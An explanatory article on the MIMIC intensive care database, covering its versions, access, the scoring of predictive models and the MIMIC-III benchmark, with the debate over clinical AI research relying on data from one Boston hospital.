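# Relying on one patient database: MIMIC and its effects on clinical AI research

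## What MIMIC is and how much research rests on it

MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a free database of de-identified records from patients at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The Laboratory for Computational Physiology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) builds it with the hospital, and researchers anywhere in the world can apply to download it. Many use it to create models that predict which critically ill patients will die, develop sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or lose kidney function. No other database supports as much of this work. Much of what researchers believe about AI in intensive care therefore comes from the patients, staff and record-keeping of a single hospital. Researchers disagree about whether this does harm and, if so, how much.

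### From the bedside to the database

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose organs are failing or close to failing, and its staff record almost everything they measure. Bedside monitors track heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen continuously, and about once an hour a nurse checks the readings and enters them in the chart. Laboratory results arrive through a separate system. Staff also record infusions, fluid intake and output, procedures such as dialysis, and notes on the patient's progress. The hospital then assigns diagnosis codes to the admission, mainly for billing. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission, even though half of the ICU stays lasted about two days or less.

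The MIT team copies the records from the hospital's systems, removes whatever could identify a patient, and arranges the rest in linked tables. A typical row holds a patient number, a time, the thing measured and its value. The team deletes names, addresses and telephone numbers. It also moves all of a patient's dates into the future by the same random number of days, which differs from patient to patient. An admission from 2009 may therefore be dated 2143, but two blood tests taken four hours apart remain four hours apart. Software searches the written notes for names and other identifying details and blanks them out. Very old patients would be easy to recognise, so MIMIC-III lists anyone over 89 with an age of more than 300.

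Beyond that, the team changes as little as it can. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) explain in *MIMIC-IV* that they deliberately did not clean the data in the latest version, because they wanted it to look like real hospital records, and they warn users to expect some implausible values. Each research group therefore decides for itself what to exclude, and two groups that ask the same question can easily end up with different sets of patients.

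The data also "reflect the idiosyncrasies of that practice", according to the same documentation. The chart includes only the blood tests that somebody ordered, and doctors order more tests when they are worried. A model fitted to such records learns some of one hospital's habits along with the physiology.

### Versions II, III and IV

The original MIMIC, from the 1990s, covered just over 90 patients. The versions researchers use today, or used until recently, are far larger.

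| Version | Years of admission | Patients | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 2001–2008 | Over 32,000, including more than 7,000 newborns | Vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, fluids, notes; monitor waveforms for some patients |
| MIMIC-III | 2001–2012 | 38,597 adults (53,423 ICU stays) and 7,870 newborns | Vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, notes, imaging reports, billing codes, deaths after discharge |
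| MIMIC-IV | 2008–2022 | 364,627, of whom 65,366 had an ICU stay (94,458 stays) | ICU records plus hospital-wide orders, prescriptions and drug administration; links to separate sets of notes, emergency records and chest X-rays |

Scott, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Accessing the public MIMIC-II intensive care relational database for clinical research*, date the official release of MIMIC-II to 2006, though the MIMIC-III paper gives 2010. MIMIC-II had just over 500 approved users by the end of 2012. MIMIC-III reached its last listed version, 1.4, in September 2016, according to MIMIC's *Release notes*. MIMIC-IV first became public in August 2020. Version 3.0, in July 2024, added admissions from 2020 to 2022, and version 3.1, in October 2024, fixed small errors. Version 3.1 is still current, and PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC, used it in the download instructions in its *2026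 News* (2026) in November 2026. The most recent patients in the database were therefore admitted about four years ago.

MIMIC-IV includes 364,627 patients, but 141,175 of them came only to the emergency department and never stayed in the hospital. The relevant number for intensive care research is 65,366, still about 70% more adults than in MIMIC-III.

MIMIC-IV also eased a problem that the shifted dates had created. Medicine changed between 2001 and 2012, but the dates in MIMIC-III do not reveal the year in which a patient came. Researchers can only tell the earlier years from the later ones, because the hospital switched to a different bedside record system around 2008 and the tables show which system a patient's data came from. MIMIC-IV gives each patient a three-year band, so researchers can build a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones. *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (MIT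 Laboratory for Computational Physiology, 2020) lists the bands among the main changes. Since November 2022 the team has also held back a group of patients, 15,748 at first, as a test set.

The versions of MIMIC overlap: MIMIC-III covers all the years of MIMIC-II, and both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV cover 2008 to 2012. Because the MIMIC team gave every patient a new number in MIMIC-IV, nobody outside the team can match patients between the two sets. Someone who builds a model on MIMIC-III and tests it on MIMIC-IV may be testing it on some of the same patients, and is certainly testing it on data from the same hospital. The team has published a subset of MIMIC-III that leaves out everyone who is also in MIMIC-IV. Using it avoids the overlap in patients, but the data still come from the same hospital.

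### Who can get the data

Access is free but requires approval. An applicant registers with PhysioNet, preferably from an institutional email address, and names a reference, whom staff contact to confirm the applicant's identity. The applicant then completes a course on research with human participants, submits the training report and signs a data use agreement, promising to keep the data secure, not to share them and not to try to identify anyone. Johnson and colleagues wrote that analysis of MIMIC-III is unrestricted after that. In 2016 approval took at least a week. In June 2026 PhysioNet warned of significant delays because of staffing changes in the research group, a small team that new users in many countries depend on for access.

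Most hospital data are much harder to get, partly because of privacy law. Hospitals also buy their computer systems for treating and billing patients, not for research, so the records of a single stay are spread across several systems, and joining them is slow and expensive. People who do this work get little academic credit for sharing the result. In *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, Foehringer Merchant describes the experience of Tom Pollard, who around 2009 was a doctoral student working on critically ill patients at one of London's leading hospital systems. The hospital produced plenty of data, but the means of preparing them for research were still developing. Pollard found MIMIC on the internet, made it central to his dissertation, and later moved to MIT to help build the next version. Scott and colleagues noted in 2013 that other clinical databases,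 where they existed, were often private, tightly restricted or available only for a fee.

Data from one hospital's patients had become a standard test for a whole class of medical software well before anyone tried the same with intensive care. *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, a summary of a conference at MIT, reports that researchers in the 1980s normally kept their databases to themselves. A team under Roger Mark, who later led the work on MIMIC, instead gave away a collection of heart recordings with more than 100,000 expert annotations, taken from the same Boston hospital that later supplied MIMIC's data. Rival groups began comparing their algorithms on it, and the US government eventually made it part of the required evaluation of commercial products.

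### How researchers score a model

To build a predictive model, researchers take patients whose outcomes they know and divide them into two groups. They fit the model to the *training set*, adjusting it until its predictions match what happened. They then measure its performance on the *test set*, the patients they left out of the fitting, because a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them. A *benchmark* fixes the dataset, the task and the performance measure so that researchers can directly compare models from different teams.

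The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not.

| Patient | Predicted risk of death | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Died |
| B | 0.50 | Survived |
| C | 0.30 | Died |
| D | 0.20 | Survived |
| E | 0.10 | Survived |

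Two patients died and three survived, which makes six pairs of one death and one survivor. Patient A, who died, has a higher predicted risk than all three survivors, so those three pairs are ranked correctly. Patient C, who also died, has a higher predicted risk than D and E but a lower one than B, so two of those pairs are ranked correctly and one is not. The AUROC is five out of six, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

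AUROC has a weakness when the outcome is rare. Suppose the hospital adds 95 more survivors, all with predicted risks below 0.30. The model still gets only one pair wrong, now out of 196, so its AUROC rises to 0.995. But a doctor who wants to catch both deaths must still accept an alarm for patient B.

The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is a response to this. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of deaths that set off an alarm. An alarm for A alone has a precision of 1 and catches half of the deaths. Catching C as well means lowering the threshold past B, which reduces precision to two thirds. A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each death caught, which gives 0.83 here (it equals the AUROC for the first five patients only by coincidence). Adding the 95 easy survivors doesn't change it. But the AUPRC depends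 on how common the outcome is. A model that guesses at random scores roughly the outcome's rate, so an AUPRC of 0.30 would be poor for an outcome that a quarter of patients have and impressive for one that 2% have.

*Calibration* is how well the predicted risks match the actual rates of the outcome, which neither measure assesses. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the patients assigned a 10% risk have the outcome. The five risks in the table add up to 1.9 expected deaths, close to the two that occurred. Halving every risk would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but would lower the expected deaths to about one. Such an underestimate would be a serious error for a doctor who bases treatment on whether the risk passes some threshold.

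*External validation* means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data. If that source is MIMIC, a good score shows only that the model works on other patients from the same Boston hospital.

### The MIMIC-III benchmark

For years, groups working on MIMIC chose their own patients, variables and outcome definitions, so their scores could not be compared. In *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) wanted to do for medicine what ImageNet, a public image-recognition contest, had done for computer vision, where the winning error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. They published code that turns MIMIC-III into a standard dataset, which anyone with access to the database could use "without extensive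 knowledge of medicine or clinical data". This opened the field to many computer scientists, some of whom might not notice when a label made little clinical sense.

The code drops patients under 18 and every hospital admission with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units. This leaves 42,276 stays by 33,798 patients, with each stay described by 17 physiological variables plus basics such as height and age. The designers set aside 15 percent of the patients as a fixed test set for four tasks and asked people to use it as rarely as possible.

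In the best-known task, a model uses data from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay to predict whether the patient will die in the hospital. Excluding shorter stays leaves 21,139, of which 13.2% ended in death.

The second task is predicting deterioration, which the paper calls decompensation. Every hour from the fourth hour of the stay, the model estimates whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. The patient does so in only 2% of about 3.4 million cases, and the AUPRC is useful for data this imbalanced. The task uses death as a proxy for deterioration, as tests of hospital warning scores commonly do. A patient who rapidly gets worse but is rescued by staff is therefore counted as not having deteriorated.

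For length of stay, the model predicts every hour how much longer the patient will remain, using ten categories from less than a day to more than two weeks. The designers' own models did worst on this task, and the designers suspected that telling a three-day stay from a four-day stay is inherently hard.

The last task is to identify which of 25 conditions, such as sepsis or diabetes, a patient has. The labels come from billing codes, which don't record when in the stay a diagnosis was made, so the model reads the whole stay before it answers. The task therefore classifies past stays and does not involve forecasting. Results varied a lot by condition, with an AUROC of 0.91 for acute cerebrovascular disease (mostly strokes) and 0.68 for ordinary high blood pressure, the most common of the 25.

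Harutyunyan and colleagues also supplied scores for later groups to beat. They compared logistic regression, a classical method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, with a type of neural network that processes the measurements in time order. The networks scored higher on every task. For predicting hospital death, most of the differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance because the test set has only 3,236 stays. A later model that beats the previous best on that task by a small margin may therefore not be better. They assessed calibration only with plots, which showed that logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk of death. They also acknowledged that their best deterioration model, despite an AUROC of 0.91, did not assign a high risk to a few patients even in their last hour of life.

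### How much of the field uses MIMIC

Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*. They searched for clinical studies that used any of four freely available databases: MIMIC in its three versions; eICU, which covers stays from 208 US hospitals; and two European databases, from Amsterdam and Bern. They found 1,307 studies up to August 2022. MIMIC-III appears in 905 of them, MIMIC-IV in 197, MIMIC-II in 107, eICU in 196, the Amsterdam database in six and the Bern database in none.

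These figures add up to more than 1,307 because some studies used several databases. Of the 1,296 studies for which the review gives the number of databases, 1,186 used just one. Since eICU and Amsterdam together account for only 202 uses, at least 1,094 of those 1,296 studies, or 84%, must have used some version of MIMIC. The number of papers also grew steeply, with 967 of the 1,307 dating from 2020 or later.

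More than half of the corresponding authors (689) worked in China, 370 worked in the United States, and fewer than 40 worked in the United Kingdom, which ranked third. Over 70% of these papers therefore came from outside the United States, where nearly all of the patients were treated. The most common topics were the heart and circulation (333 studies) and infection, chiefly sepsis (324), followed by kidney and metabolic disorders (231) and breathing (203). Two-thirds of the studies took death as their main outcome, probably in part because it is easy to define and hospitals record it reliably. A little under half of the studies (594) built predictive models. The rest looked for associations, such as between a treatment and survival, and 84% of those reported a statistically significant result, which suggests that many null results were never published.

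The predictive models had a median AUROC of 0.84, with the middle half between 0.78 and 0.89. Established bedside scores, the point systems that doctors have used for decades to grade how ill a patient is, had a median of 0.733 in the studies that included them for comparison. The gap between these medians overstates how much better the new models are. The medians describe different groups of studies, since 436 studies reported an AUROC but only about 130 comparisons with a bedside score went into the second figure. The new models also had an advantage because researchers fitted and tested most of them on patients from the same Boston hospital, whereas the designers of the bedside scores had worked with patients from elsewhere.

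Kallout and colleagues reviewed only studies that used open databases, so their review cannot give MIMIC's share of all research on prediction in intensive care. Rockenschaub and colleagues (2025) had no such restriction, and 344 of the 572 prediction studies they counted (60%) used MIMIC. *Dynamic Prediction of Patient Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit* (Lapp, Roper and colleagues, 2023), a smaller review with different inclusion rules, found nearly the same share. It covered 36 studies of models that update their predictions as new measurements come in, and 21 of those models (58%) had been developed on MIMIC. That percentage is rough because the sample is small, and the review excluded cancer, trauma and COVID-19. Researchers who start with their own patients also tend to use MIMIC when they need data from another hospital. Only four of the 36 studies included an external validation,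 and all four used MIMIC-III or eICU for it.

The literature has kept growing since those searches ended. In *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV*, Ho, Ben Salem and colleagues (2026) found 1,150 articles from 2021 to 2024 on MIMIC-IV alone. That is surely an undercount, since they searched one index and required the database's name in the title, abstract or keywords. PhysioNet's page listed 5,673 publications citing MIMIC-IV in November 2026, but this is a rougher measure of use, because it includes papers that cite the database without using it and misses those that use it without citing it.

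Not all of this is AI research. Among the MIMIC-IV articles that list keywords, only 12% include machine learning. Much of the rest tests whether a simple index calculated from blood values, such as one that combines triglycerides and glucose, is associated with later death in some group of patients. However, the literature index that Ho and colleagues searched covers mainly journals, and machine-learning researchers often publish at conferences. Thomas Heldt, an MIT professor who works on PhysioNet, told Foehringer Merchant that researchers in health-related machine learning and AI now dominate its user community. They also use MIMIC in work on newer kinds of AI systems. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a 2026 paper on AI that works through medical cases by itself, takes its patients from MIMIC-IV.

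## Three views of relying on one database

Some researchers think that relying on MIMIC distorts what the field studies and believes. Defenders of MIMIC reply that without a shared open database, hardly anyone could check anyone else's results. Others think that both camps are wrong to want a model that works in every hospital, and that each hospital should test models on its own patients. These views overlap enough that one of MIMIC's makers has co-written papers supporting each of them.

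### Reliance distorts the field

The critics' argument combines work on machine learning in general with work on medicine:

1. Researchers tend to study the questions that their data can answer. When most of them use the same database, its contents largely decide what the field studies.
2. A model fitted to one hospital's records learns that hospital's habits as well as general facts about illness.
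3. A test set from the same hospital contains the same habits, so a model that depends on them still scores well.
4. Researchers, journals and companies treat a higher score on the standard dataset as progress in medicine.

It follows that reliance on MIMIC distorts both the field's choice of questions and its picture of its own progress.

The best evidence on how research concentrates on a few datasets comes from outside medicine. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) analysed 26,691 machine-learning papers from Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use. They sorted the papers by task, such as face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. This measure, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, a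 task with four datasets, one used seven times and the others once each, has a coefficient of 0.60 after the small-sample correction that Koch and colleagues applied. The median task in 2020 had the same coefficient. Allowing for the size and age of the tasks, they estimated a rise of 0.11 since 2015. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses.

The same formula gives about 0.9 for the four open intensive care databases that Kallout and colleagues counted, counting all versions of MIMIC as one. Their count excludes private data, so intensive care research as a whole is less concentrated.

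Koch and colleagues attribute the pattern to incentives. Researchers who want to publish need a good score on a dataset that reviewers recognise, while building a new dataset is slow and earns less credit. Researchers do build new ones, but others rarely adopt them. Adoption of the free intensive care databases from Amsterdam and Bern has been similarly limited. Newer work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, also finds that influence is concentrated. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) reports that three of 424 organisations hold nearly half of "benchmark authority", its measure of the influence of the tests that organisations contributed.

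None of this proves distortion, which Koch and colleagues describe as a risk but did not measure. They also suggest that the institutions behind popular datasets influence what a field studies, but they left it to others to provide evidence. The 2022 review *Machine learning for medical imaging* concludes that the availability of datasets often guides research on methods more than clinical relevance does. MIMIC studies often predict death, which fits this conclusion because hospitals record deaths reliably. But doctors would care about predicting death whatever database they had.

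A test set can hide a model's dependence on hospital habits. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers trained a model to detect hip fractures on X-rays from several sites and tested it on other X-rays from the same collection, where its AUROC was 0.78. When the researchers compared fracture patients only with patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the X-rays on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered them, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from clues about the patient and the hospital's routine, and little came from the bone itself. The ordinary test set contained the same clues, so testing on it did not reveal the problem. MIMIC contains many similar clues, such as which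 blood tests a worried doctor ordered.

Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, studied where the data for clinical AI come from. They used a text classifier to pick out 7,314 relevant studies from papers published in 2019, then read two random samples of 300. Of the 505 papers that named the source of their data, 40.8% used American data and 13.7% used Chinese data. The United Kingdom and Germany accounted for about 6% each.

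These percentages are rough. The United States accounted for 48.8% of one sample and 32.7% of the other, a wider gap than chance would normally produce. They are also weak evidence about intensive care, which received only 13 of the 540 specialty labels the readers assigned, while radiology received about 40%.

Celi and colleagues describe two ways narrow data can do harm. Suppose doctors in Vietnam want to predict deaths from COVID-19 with a model built only on American patients. Doctors unaware of the mismatch may give the predictions too much weight when deciding whether to step up or withdraw treatment. Those who know about it may refuse to use the model, and then only American patients benefit. Celi and colleagues conclude that a model that performs flawlessly where researchers built it "may fail altogether elsewhere".

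Most researchers who use MIMIC know this. *Artificial Intelligence in Predictive Healthcare* (2025), a systematic review, names MIMIC as an example of the single-centre data behind many models, and reports that most of the studies it covered raised lack of external validity as a major concern. This somewhat weakens the fourth premise, because researchers who list the problem as a limitation have not confused a MIMIC score with success in medicine. But readers may still rank models by their scores, even when a paper states the limitation.

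Hardly anyone disputes that a model learns some patterns specific to the hospital where its data was collected. The critics' case depends on the stronger claim that these patterns make predictions fail in other hospitals or change which models look best.

### An open database keeps the field checkable

Defenders of MIMIC compare it with what researchers would otherwise use:

1. Researchers can compare two models fairly only if they test both on the same patients with the same definitions.
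2. Outsiders can find the mistakes in a study only if they can get its data and code.
3. Most hospitals will not release their data. Without MIMIC, many researchers would turn to private records that nobody else can examine, and many others would have no data at all.
4. An open database trains newcomers and admits people without hospital ties, so more people, from more places, are in a position to notice mistakes.

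Relying on MIMIC therefore makes research on AI in intensive care more trustworthy, even if the database has serious gaps.

Rogers, Wang and Lu (2021), three researchers at a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory, argue much of this case in an opinion article, *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care*. They call MIMIC a common ground for developing and validating methods. They cite its more than 4,000 users in over 30 countries as of 2017, and international events where doctors and data scientists work on the database together. Critics had complained that models built on MIMIC had not been shown to be safe or effective on real wards. Rogers and colleagues accept that the complaint has merit, but they think it overlooks the purpose of such studies. In their view, early work on open data lays the basis for a medical product and does not have to settle whether the product is safe.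 They also write that overseeing AI in use takes more than a static, limited dataset, and that MIMIC can be one building block among several.

This defence depends on someone doing the later work. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) write in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that researchers rarely study whether a model is useful after a hospital adopts it, and that external validation has become the final test by default. If they are right, many MIMIC studies are early steps that nobody follows up.

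Some of MIMIC's makers have also defended shared data. *Yes, but will it work for my patients?* (Panch, Pollard and colleagues, 2020) presents benchmark datasets as a way to drive clinically relevant research.

Research on geospatial foundation models, large models trained on satellite images and similar data, is an example of work without a common test. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) covers 152 papers that together used 401 different benchmarks. More than a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular ones. The number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Readers often have no way to find out which model is best. The field's Gini coefficient is 0.51, not far below the 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found for the median task, so a field can have a fairly high coefficient even when most of its papers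 don't share a test.

A shared database doesn't make results comparable by itself, either: groups working on MIMIC also needed a benchmark that fixed the patients and definitions.

Defenders of relying on MIMIC argue that the alternative is private data. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019) reviewed over 100 recent papers and found that health research compared poorly with more established areas of machine learning, particularly in access to data and code. Koch and colleagues worry about concentration but accept part of the defenders' case. They give anonymised medical records as an example of data that only a few elite institutions can obtain, and consider this one valid reason to expect a field to concentrate on few datasets. They add that some focus on a benchmark is healthy, because researchers need to work with it for a while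 to establish what it measures.

Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) note in *Global healthcare fairness* that MIMIC's data use agreement, unlike most, requires users to share their code. Their paper is mainly about privacy, the usual objection to releasing hospital data. They looked for cases in which someone had identified patients from open health data, and found few published reports in the medical literature. Of 186 American news stories on re-identification over five years, 23 described an actual case, and none involved health data. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who secretly identified a patient would have little reason to announce it. Seastedt and colleagues conclude that restricting access would do more harm than good, and that poorer countries would lose most, because their patients would stay missing from the data that shape medicine. MIMIC cannot fill that gap itself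 because its patients are from Boston, but it has inspired similar databases in other countries.

Repeated analysis of the same data can help, but it can take years. Charpignon, Celi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and inclusion*, recount the case of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to measure pressures. One team collected data on the procedure and published its analysis in 1996. Other teams reanalysed the data and reached conflicting results, which left doctors unsure about the procedure for years. Several groups of statisticians had to work through the differences between patients who had the procedure and those who did not. If the data had stayed private, doctors would have had only the first analysis and no reason to doubt it.

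In that paper, Charpignon and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether open data bring in a wider range of researchers. They compared 2,307 papers that used MIMIC or eICU with 2,912 papers on AI in critical care that used only private data, all from 2010 to 2022.

| Measure | MIMIC or eICU | Private data |
|---|---|---|
| Authors based in low- and middle-income countries | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Papers with at least one such author | 10.1% | 6.2% |
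| US authors at minority-serving institutions | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| Authors who are probably women, judging by first name | 27.8% | 30.8% |

Open data was associated with more authors from poorer countries and from minority-serving institutions, but not with more women authors. Minority-serving institutions are American colleges and universities federally designated as serving students from ethnic minorities.

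The result for poorer countries may not hold, because the researchers could establish where the authors worked for only 1,487 of the 2,307 open-data papers, against 2,694 of the 2,912 others. If none of the remaining papers had an author from a poorer country, the difference would no longer be statistically significant. The figures also seem to leave out China, which the World Bank classes as a middle-income country. More than half of the corresponding authors in the count by Kallout and colleagues worked there, so a share of 10.1% is far too low to include it. The study therefore probably understates how many people outside rich countries work with open data. It also did not test whether a more varied group of authors finds more mistakes, which the defenders' argument depends on.

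A result that anyone can check may still not hold at other hospitals. The defenders can accept this, because they claim only that private data from one hospital would have the same fault and be harder to examine.

### No model is valid everywhere

Other researchers question the assumption that a good model should work in every hospital:

1. Patients, measurements and treatment differ between hospitals and change over time, and a model's accuracy changes with them.
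2. No number of successful tests elsewhere can therefore guarantee that a model will work in a new hospital next year.
3. Information about local practice often helps prediction, so a model that does without it in order to work everywhere tends to be less accurate anywhere.
4. A hospital that considers using a model needs to know whether it works on that hospital's patients and improves their care.

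Each hospital should therefore test a model on its own patients, before using it and repeatedly afterwards, and researchers should stop treating broad validity as the main goal.

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with an invented case in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*. Hospital A, a large specialist centre, builds a model that identifies patients at high risk of catching a contagious diarrhoeal infection in the hospital, and a study there finds that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results, because the model implicitly depended on hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use, which hospital B lacks. Hospital B should not use the model, but hospital A has no reason to give it up. Hospital A needs to know only that the model keeps working on its own future patients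 and must be updated if the antibiotic policy changes.

Their other example concerns death in intensive care, the outcome that MIMIC studies most often try to predict. Many patients die there because doctors stop treatment, a decision that depends partly on what the patient would have wanted. A model that predicts death is therefore largely predicting whose treatment will stop. Hospitals make this decision differently, so a model that is accurate in Boston could be misleading in a hospital where doctors continue treatment for longer.

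Futoma and colleagues argue that demanding universal rules often produces systems that are mediocre or poor at many hospitals when they could have worked well at one. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 study of intensive care predictions, offers some support. Its results suggest that simpler models trained only on local data often outperform complex models from elsewhere.

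They make an exception for research into the causes of a disease, where broad validity matters because the findings should not depend on one hospital's equipment or customs. Broad validity may also be achievable for some medical images, such as photographs of the retina in people with diabetes. And a hospital can learn from another how to prepare data and train, test and monitor a model, even if it cannot use the other's finished model. On this view, MIMIC could be useful for developing methods, though not for producing models that other hospitals can use as they are.

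Van Calster and colleagues supply most of the evidence that performance varies. In one example, a model that predicts death among patients hospitalized with COVID-19 was tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its AUROC averaged 0.77, with an expected range of 0.63 to 0.87 in a new group. Calibration varied much more. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, an average of 65 occurred, with an expected range of 23 to 189 in a new group. The model could therefore predict about four times the actual number of deaths in one place and about half the actual number in another.

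A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, already overestimated deaths among British and Irish patients in 2001, when it predicted a death rate of 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the predicted rate had risen to 7.6% and the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC showed no steady decline over those years, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem. A model can also make its own predictions less accurate by leading doctors to save high-risk patients, because fewer of them then die than it predicted.

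Youssef and colleagues draw the most radical conclusion, that local validation should replace external validation. They argue this partly because researchers choose outside datasets for their availability rather than for how closely the patients resemble those the model will serve. Lapp and colleagues found in their review that the available dataset in intensive care is often MIMIC or eICU. Youssef and colleagues would even be suspicious of a hospital readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between those cities.

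In their procedure, a hospital first tests the model on its own past records, if it has suitable ones. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the predictions and comparing them with what happens to the patients. It uses the same data to adjust the model and repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use. After criticism of how the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, performed in individual hospitals, its developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

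Few of their allies would go as far as replacing external validation. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local test before use, but they also want more studies that cover many hospitals, since only these show how much a model's performance varies. They object to presenting a single external validation as proof. They also question the rule at some journals that every new model needs one, because researchers may then report whichever external test went well. Futoma and colleagues call data from several hospitals the only way to establish whether a model carries over to a new hospital. *From bedside to bench* (2026), an article on predictive AI, likewise says that no tool is ever fully validated and that external validation is still essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place where researchers built it. The case for replacing external validation is weak, because a hospital choosing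 among twenty models needs some evidence before it starts its own test, and that evidence has to come from other hospitals.

Local testing also requires many patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. At the 13.2% death rate in the MIMIC-III benchmark, this means roughly 760 to 1,500 patients in total. For a complication that affects 2% of patients, it means 5,000 to 10,000. A small unit might take many years to treat that many, and by then its patients and practices would have changed. Youssef and colleagues point out that even a little local data can help adapt a model. But a sample large enough to adjust a model may be too small to show that the adjusted model is accurate.

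### Where the views part

Leo Anthony Celi, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess who works in the MIT laboratory that builds MIMIC, has contributed to all three arguments. Celi led the 2022 study of how narrow the data for clinical AI are, and co-wrote the defences of open data by Seastedt, Panch and Charpignon and their colleagues. Celi was also a senior author of the paper by Futoma and colleagues, and returned to its theme with two co-authors in *Generalisability through local validation* (Mitchell, Dee and Celi, 2021). These positions are compatible, since someone who thinks that medical data come from too few places can also want more hospitals to release data and every hospital to test what it uses. But much of the published case for open data comes from people with a stake in MIMIC, and readers should allow for that.

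The main disagreement is over how much a result from MIMIC is worth today. That depends partly on how unusual the Boston hospital is. If its patients and routines are much like those elsewhere, a model can learn them without much harm. It also depends on how much accuracy, in both calibration and ranking, models built on MIMIC lose in other hospitals. Large and unpredictable losses would support the critics and the advocates of local testing, while small ones would make a MIMIC score a reasonable guide to performance in general.

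MIMIC would be a good dataset for comparing methods if the method that does best on it usually does best when other hospitals train it on their own patients. This would be true even if no model trained on MIMIC ever worked outside Boston.

The remedies also raise factual questions. Training on data from several hospitals might make performance steadier, or every hospital might still need its own test. It is also unclear how many hospitals have enough patients and staff to run such a test.

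Repeated use of the same records could also have inflated the scores, if researchers kept the models that happened to suit this test set. The defenders expect open data to expose errors. But hundreds of studies that share the same labels and code can also share the same error, so it matters how often researchers catch such errors and whether later studies stop repeating them. The defence by Rogers and colleagues also doesn't settle how much of the evidence that a model is safe can come from stored records and how much has to come from its use with patients.

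## How far one Boston hospital differs from others

*Single-source bias* is error that arises because all of a model's data come from one institution. It is exposed by *distribution shift*, a difference between the data researchers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The local patterns a model has learned still hold, and its predictions still work, as long as it is used only in the hospital that supplied its data and that hospital doesn't change.

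Hospitals can differ in which patients they admit, how they treat them, what staff measure and when, how staff record it, and how codes define an outcome. It helps to separate these differences because some are much easier to correct for than others. Researchers need only a translation table to handle a changed code, but they may need a new model if patients are treated differently.

### Patients

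Beth Israel Deaconess is a large academic hospital. CHIA's *Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center*, a profile by the Massachusetts agency for health information, lists it as a top-level trauma centre and one of nine organ transplant centres in the state. The profile gives a 2019 case mix index, which measures how complex and therefore how costly to treat a hospital's patients are on average. The hospital's index was 1.45, above the state average of 1.16 but below the average of 1.56 for academic medical centres. The index covers all inpatients, not just those in intensive care.

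Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, examined MIMIC-IV's documentation to establish whom and what the data represent. White patients account for 65.6% of the data and male patients for 56.1%. Barlas adds that the hospital treats a smaller share of low-income patients than other hospitals do, and that various ethnic minorities are 45% to 75% less common among its patients than in the surrounding community.

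The figures on income and minorities come from the magazine US News and are a limited guide to MIMIC. Becker's Hospital Review's *What US News’ equity analysis reveals about racial gaps in hospital care* explains that the magazine used Medicare records from 2015 to 2019 and looked at local patients who had elective care. Medicare mainly insures people aged 65 and over, whereas MIMIC includes younger adults and many emergencies. About 80% of US hospitals also fell short of their community on the magazine's measure. The Lown Institute's *Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center* page gives the hospital an A for inclusivity, ranking it 683rd of 2,553 hospitals for how closely its patients match the community in income, race and education. Both results can be true, because a hospital can fall short of its community and still do better than most. But the Lown Institute (2025) also selects hospitals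 and patients from Medicare data on people aged 65 and over, so its grade is no better as a guide to MIMIC.

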